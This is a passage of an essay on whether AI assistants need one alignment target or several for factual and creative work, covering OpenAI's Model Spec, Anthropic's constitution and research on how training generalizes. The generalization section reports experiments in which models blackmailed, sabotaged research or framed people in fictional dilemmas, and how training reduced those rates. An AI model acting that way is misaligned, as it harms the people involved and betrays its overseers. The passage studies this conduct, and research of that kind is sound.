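| Ease of testing | Easy to try, but each new prompt can change the behaviour | Each variant has a clear standard, but the router and any handover need their own tests | One assistant to test, but it is hard to tell whether the reward model uses the label |
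| User control | High if the operator allows it | A choice of variant at most | None unless the assistant also takes the label as input |

Testing is harder than the table suggests, because a model can give the right answer without applying the right standard. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) studied models that were meant to follow the policies of different organizations. In one domain, the models' outputs were about equally accurate, even though their decision processes differed greatly in how well they matched the policy. A developer who checked only the outputs would have thought the models equally faithful. Similarly, an assistant might produce a correct list about Curie because she is famous, then invent freely when asked about an obscure chemist.

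### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

The leading companies already use written principles whose rules change with the context. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes OpenAI's Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current version on October 29, 2026. That version is organized around five values: being faithful to what people intend, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, supporting human agency, and care.

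According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the Spec defines honesty as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Care includes following the relevant social and professional norms and doing work that people can rely on. A new subsection tells the model to use conversations, memories and other evidence to understand what people want. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model subject to both. The Spec therefore combines at least three of the candidate targets. It is a written text that takes intent as its foundation and includes the norms of the role as part of care.

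OpenAI's earlier rules show how such a document can treat accuracy and invention differently. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the early 2025 version put factual accuracy and creativity under one heading, "Do the best work". *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that the rules against lying and factual errors were user-level, meaning that a user or anyone with more authority could change them, while "Be creative" was only a guideline, which carried less force. A request for fiction could suspend the rule against saying false things, but without such a request the assistant was to put accuracy first.

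Mowshowitz's review of the new version, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), found it similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main criticism was that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. An example in which the user wants only a story, or only a date, would not help an assistant with a mixed request like the one involving Curie's harmless tube. OpenAI has also retired much of its detailed style guidance, which leaves more of the writing to the model's judgment and therefore to the preferences it learned in training.

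Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude draws the line between fact and fiction much as Searle did. Its honesty norms apply to sincere assertions, which are first-person claims that something is true. The standard for these is high and includes calibrated uncertainty. The norms don't apply to performative assertions, which both sides understand don't directly express Claude's own views, so Claude isn't lying when it brainstorms, argues one side in an essay or plays a role at a user's request. Under the constitution, Claude should also weigh the value of creative work against the chance that someone is using a story as a cover for getting harmful information.

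This distinction handles the Curie request, because the story is performative and the list is sincere. It is also better than a flat rule against saying anything untrue, which would forbid fiction. Even with an exception for clear requests, such a rule might make an assistant reluctant to speculate when a user wants ideas. But the distinction only determines when Claude may say false things. It doesn't make a story good or give Claude a reason to tell the next user a different one.

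### Whether principles carry over between contexts

A principle in a document has no effect until training gets the model to apply it, including in situations the training didn't cover. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence of this in *Teaching Claude Why*. They placed older Claude models in fictional dilemmas where the model could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took such an action in 22% of cases.

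Training the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining temptations very similar to those in the test lowered the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this data it reached about 1%. A second dataset, much less like the test, consisted of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice in line with the constitution. About 3 million tokens of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of the near-copies of the test, and the resulting model also did better in a broader audit. Having Claude rewrite its draft answers to fit the constitution was critical, since the rate was 19% without that step.

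Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution, together with fictional stories of AIs behaving well. This cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

The experiments concern ethical conduct and don't compare factual with creative requests, but two findings bear on fact and fiction. The researchers think the untreated model read the test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in such a story would. It misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation. If they are right, the model went wrong partly because it treated a task as fiction. They also found that training on documents led to better recall of the constitution's content and less hallucination than training on question-and-answer chats. They suspect the chats could teach a model that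 the assistant makes things up when asked about the subject.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that explanations affect what a model learns from examples. Li and colleagues trained models on documents discussing a set of principles before the usual alignment training. Two models that then received identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which principles their documents discussed. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) found that training against single failures, such as deception, carried over to a new benchmark, to longer conversations and to models up to 4.7 times as large. This transfer is narrower because the failure stays the same while the test changes.

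However, Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey is on the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside its models, and he published the post in December, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*. His statement is a general judgment about training in practice, so it can be true even if some methods do much better than most.

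Kutasov and colleagues' results include the kind of failure he describes. Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero after Anthropic trained it on near-copies of the dilemmas, but the model misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. Even models trained on the constitution gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think. The most likely reading of both sources is that examples alone tend to teach narrow habits, and that explanations and varied data broaden them by an amount nobody can yet predict. So a developer can't safely assume that an assistant that is careful about dates in encyclopedia answers will be equally careful in a list at the end of a story.

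A model from economics helps to explain why transfer is hard to count on. Gao and Wolitzky (2026), in *Training for Alignment*, imagine a trainer who can prescribe an agent's behaviour in some situations and hopes that the agent's own inclinations will change in the others. The agent adopts a new bias that balances its old inclinations against its training. Suppose, as a simplified case, that losses are squared errors, one bias governs every situation, the trainer covers half of the situations, and the agent gives its old and new biases equal weight. The new bias is then

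$$b = \frac{b_0 + a}{2},$$

where $b_0$ is the old bias and $a$ is the behaviour the trainer prescribes, both measured from what the trainer really wants. Let the bias be overconfidence, starting at 1. If the trainer prescribes perfect calibration ($a = 0$), overconfidence in the untrained half falls to 0.5, and the average squared error is 0.125. If the trainer prescribes slightly too much caution ($a = -0.2$), it falls to 0.4 and the average error is 0.10. Gao and Wolitzky find that such over-correction is part of optimal training in their main model.

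The result depends on how the agent's biases are linked. Gao and Wolitzky also show that if the agent can have any pattern of biases across situations, generalization has no value and the trainer can only correct behaviour case by case. This is a problem for an assistant that handles both facts and fiction. It needs to be strict about dates and free with plots, but the more independently it can behave in each context, the less its training in one helps in another. Training a principle such as "be accurate whenever you assert something" might avoid the problem, because the principle is the same everywhere and only its consequences differ. Kutasov and colleagues' results make that plausible for ethics. A similar experiment could test it for facts by teaching a model the principle using only encyclopedia questions, then checking whether the details it lists as true after writing a story are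 accurate.

### One target or several

Mixed requests are the best argument for one target applied by context. A children's librarian may read a story aloud and then answer a question about whether dragons existed. These tasks don't hold her to conflicting standards, because a good librarian knows when she is pretending and when she is informing. An assistant with the same understanding could handle the Curie story, its list and a follow-up question about radium's dangers without a router. It could also handle kinds of writing its developer never listed, such as a museum label in verse. Separate targets would need a rule for every boundary between them, and those rules would amount to a shared target.

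The case for separate targets rests on how unreliable this understanding still is. Someone who asks for a drug dose doesn't need an assistant that can invent, and may be harmed if it misjudges the context even once. A model that only answers factual questions can be trained and tested against a strict standard that doesn't depend on such judgments. Separation also limits side effects to one model. Samuel and colleagues, for example, saw compliance with harmful requests rise after they trained a model for creative variety, and a developer would much rather find that in a story-writing variant than in the assistant that everyone uses. Finally, a single document that sets the standard for facts, fiction and advice gives the company that writes it a lot of influence over all three. Newspapers, novelists and hospitals have their own standards, and might reasonably want to keep them.

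Choosing one target, however, doesn't commit a developer to one set of weights. A company could train a medical variant and a fiction variant under the same written principles, which would require both to be honest when they assert something. It could also train one model to apply standards that a hospital and a publisher had written separately. For the drug dose, a separate variant under shared principles gives the user a stricter check with little loss. The Curie request, by contrast, needs a model that can both write the story and identify which parts of it are true.
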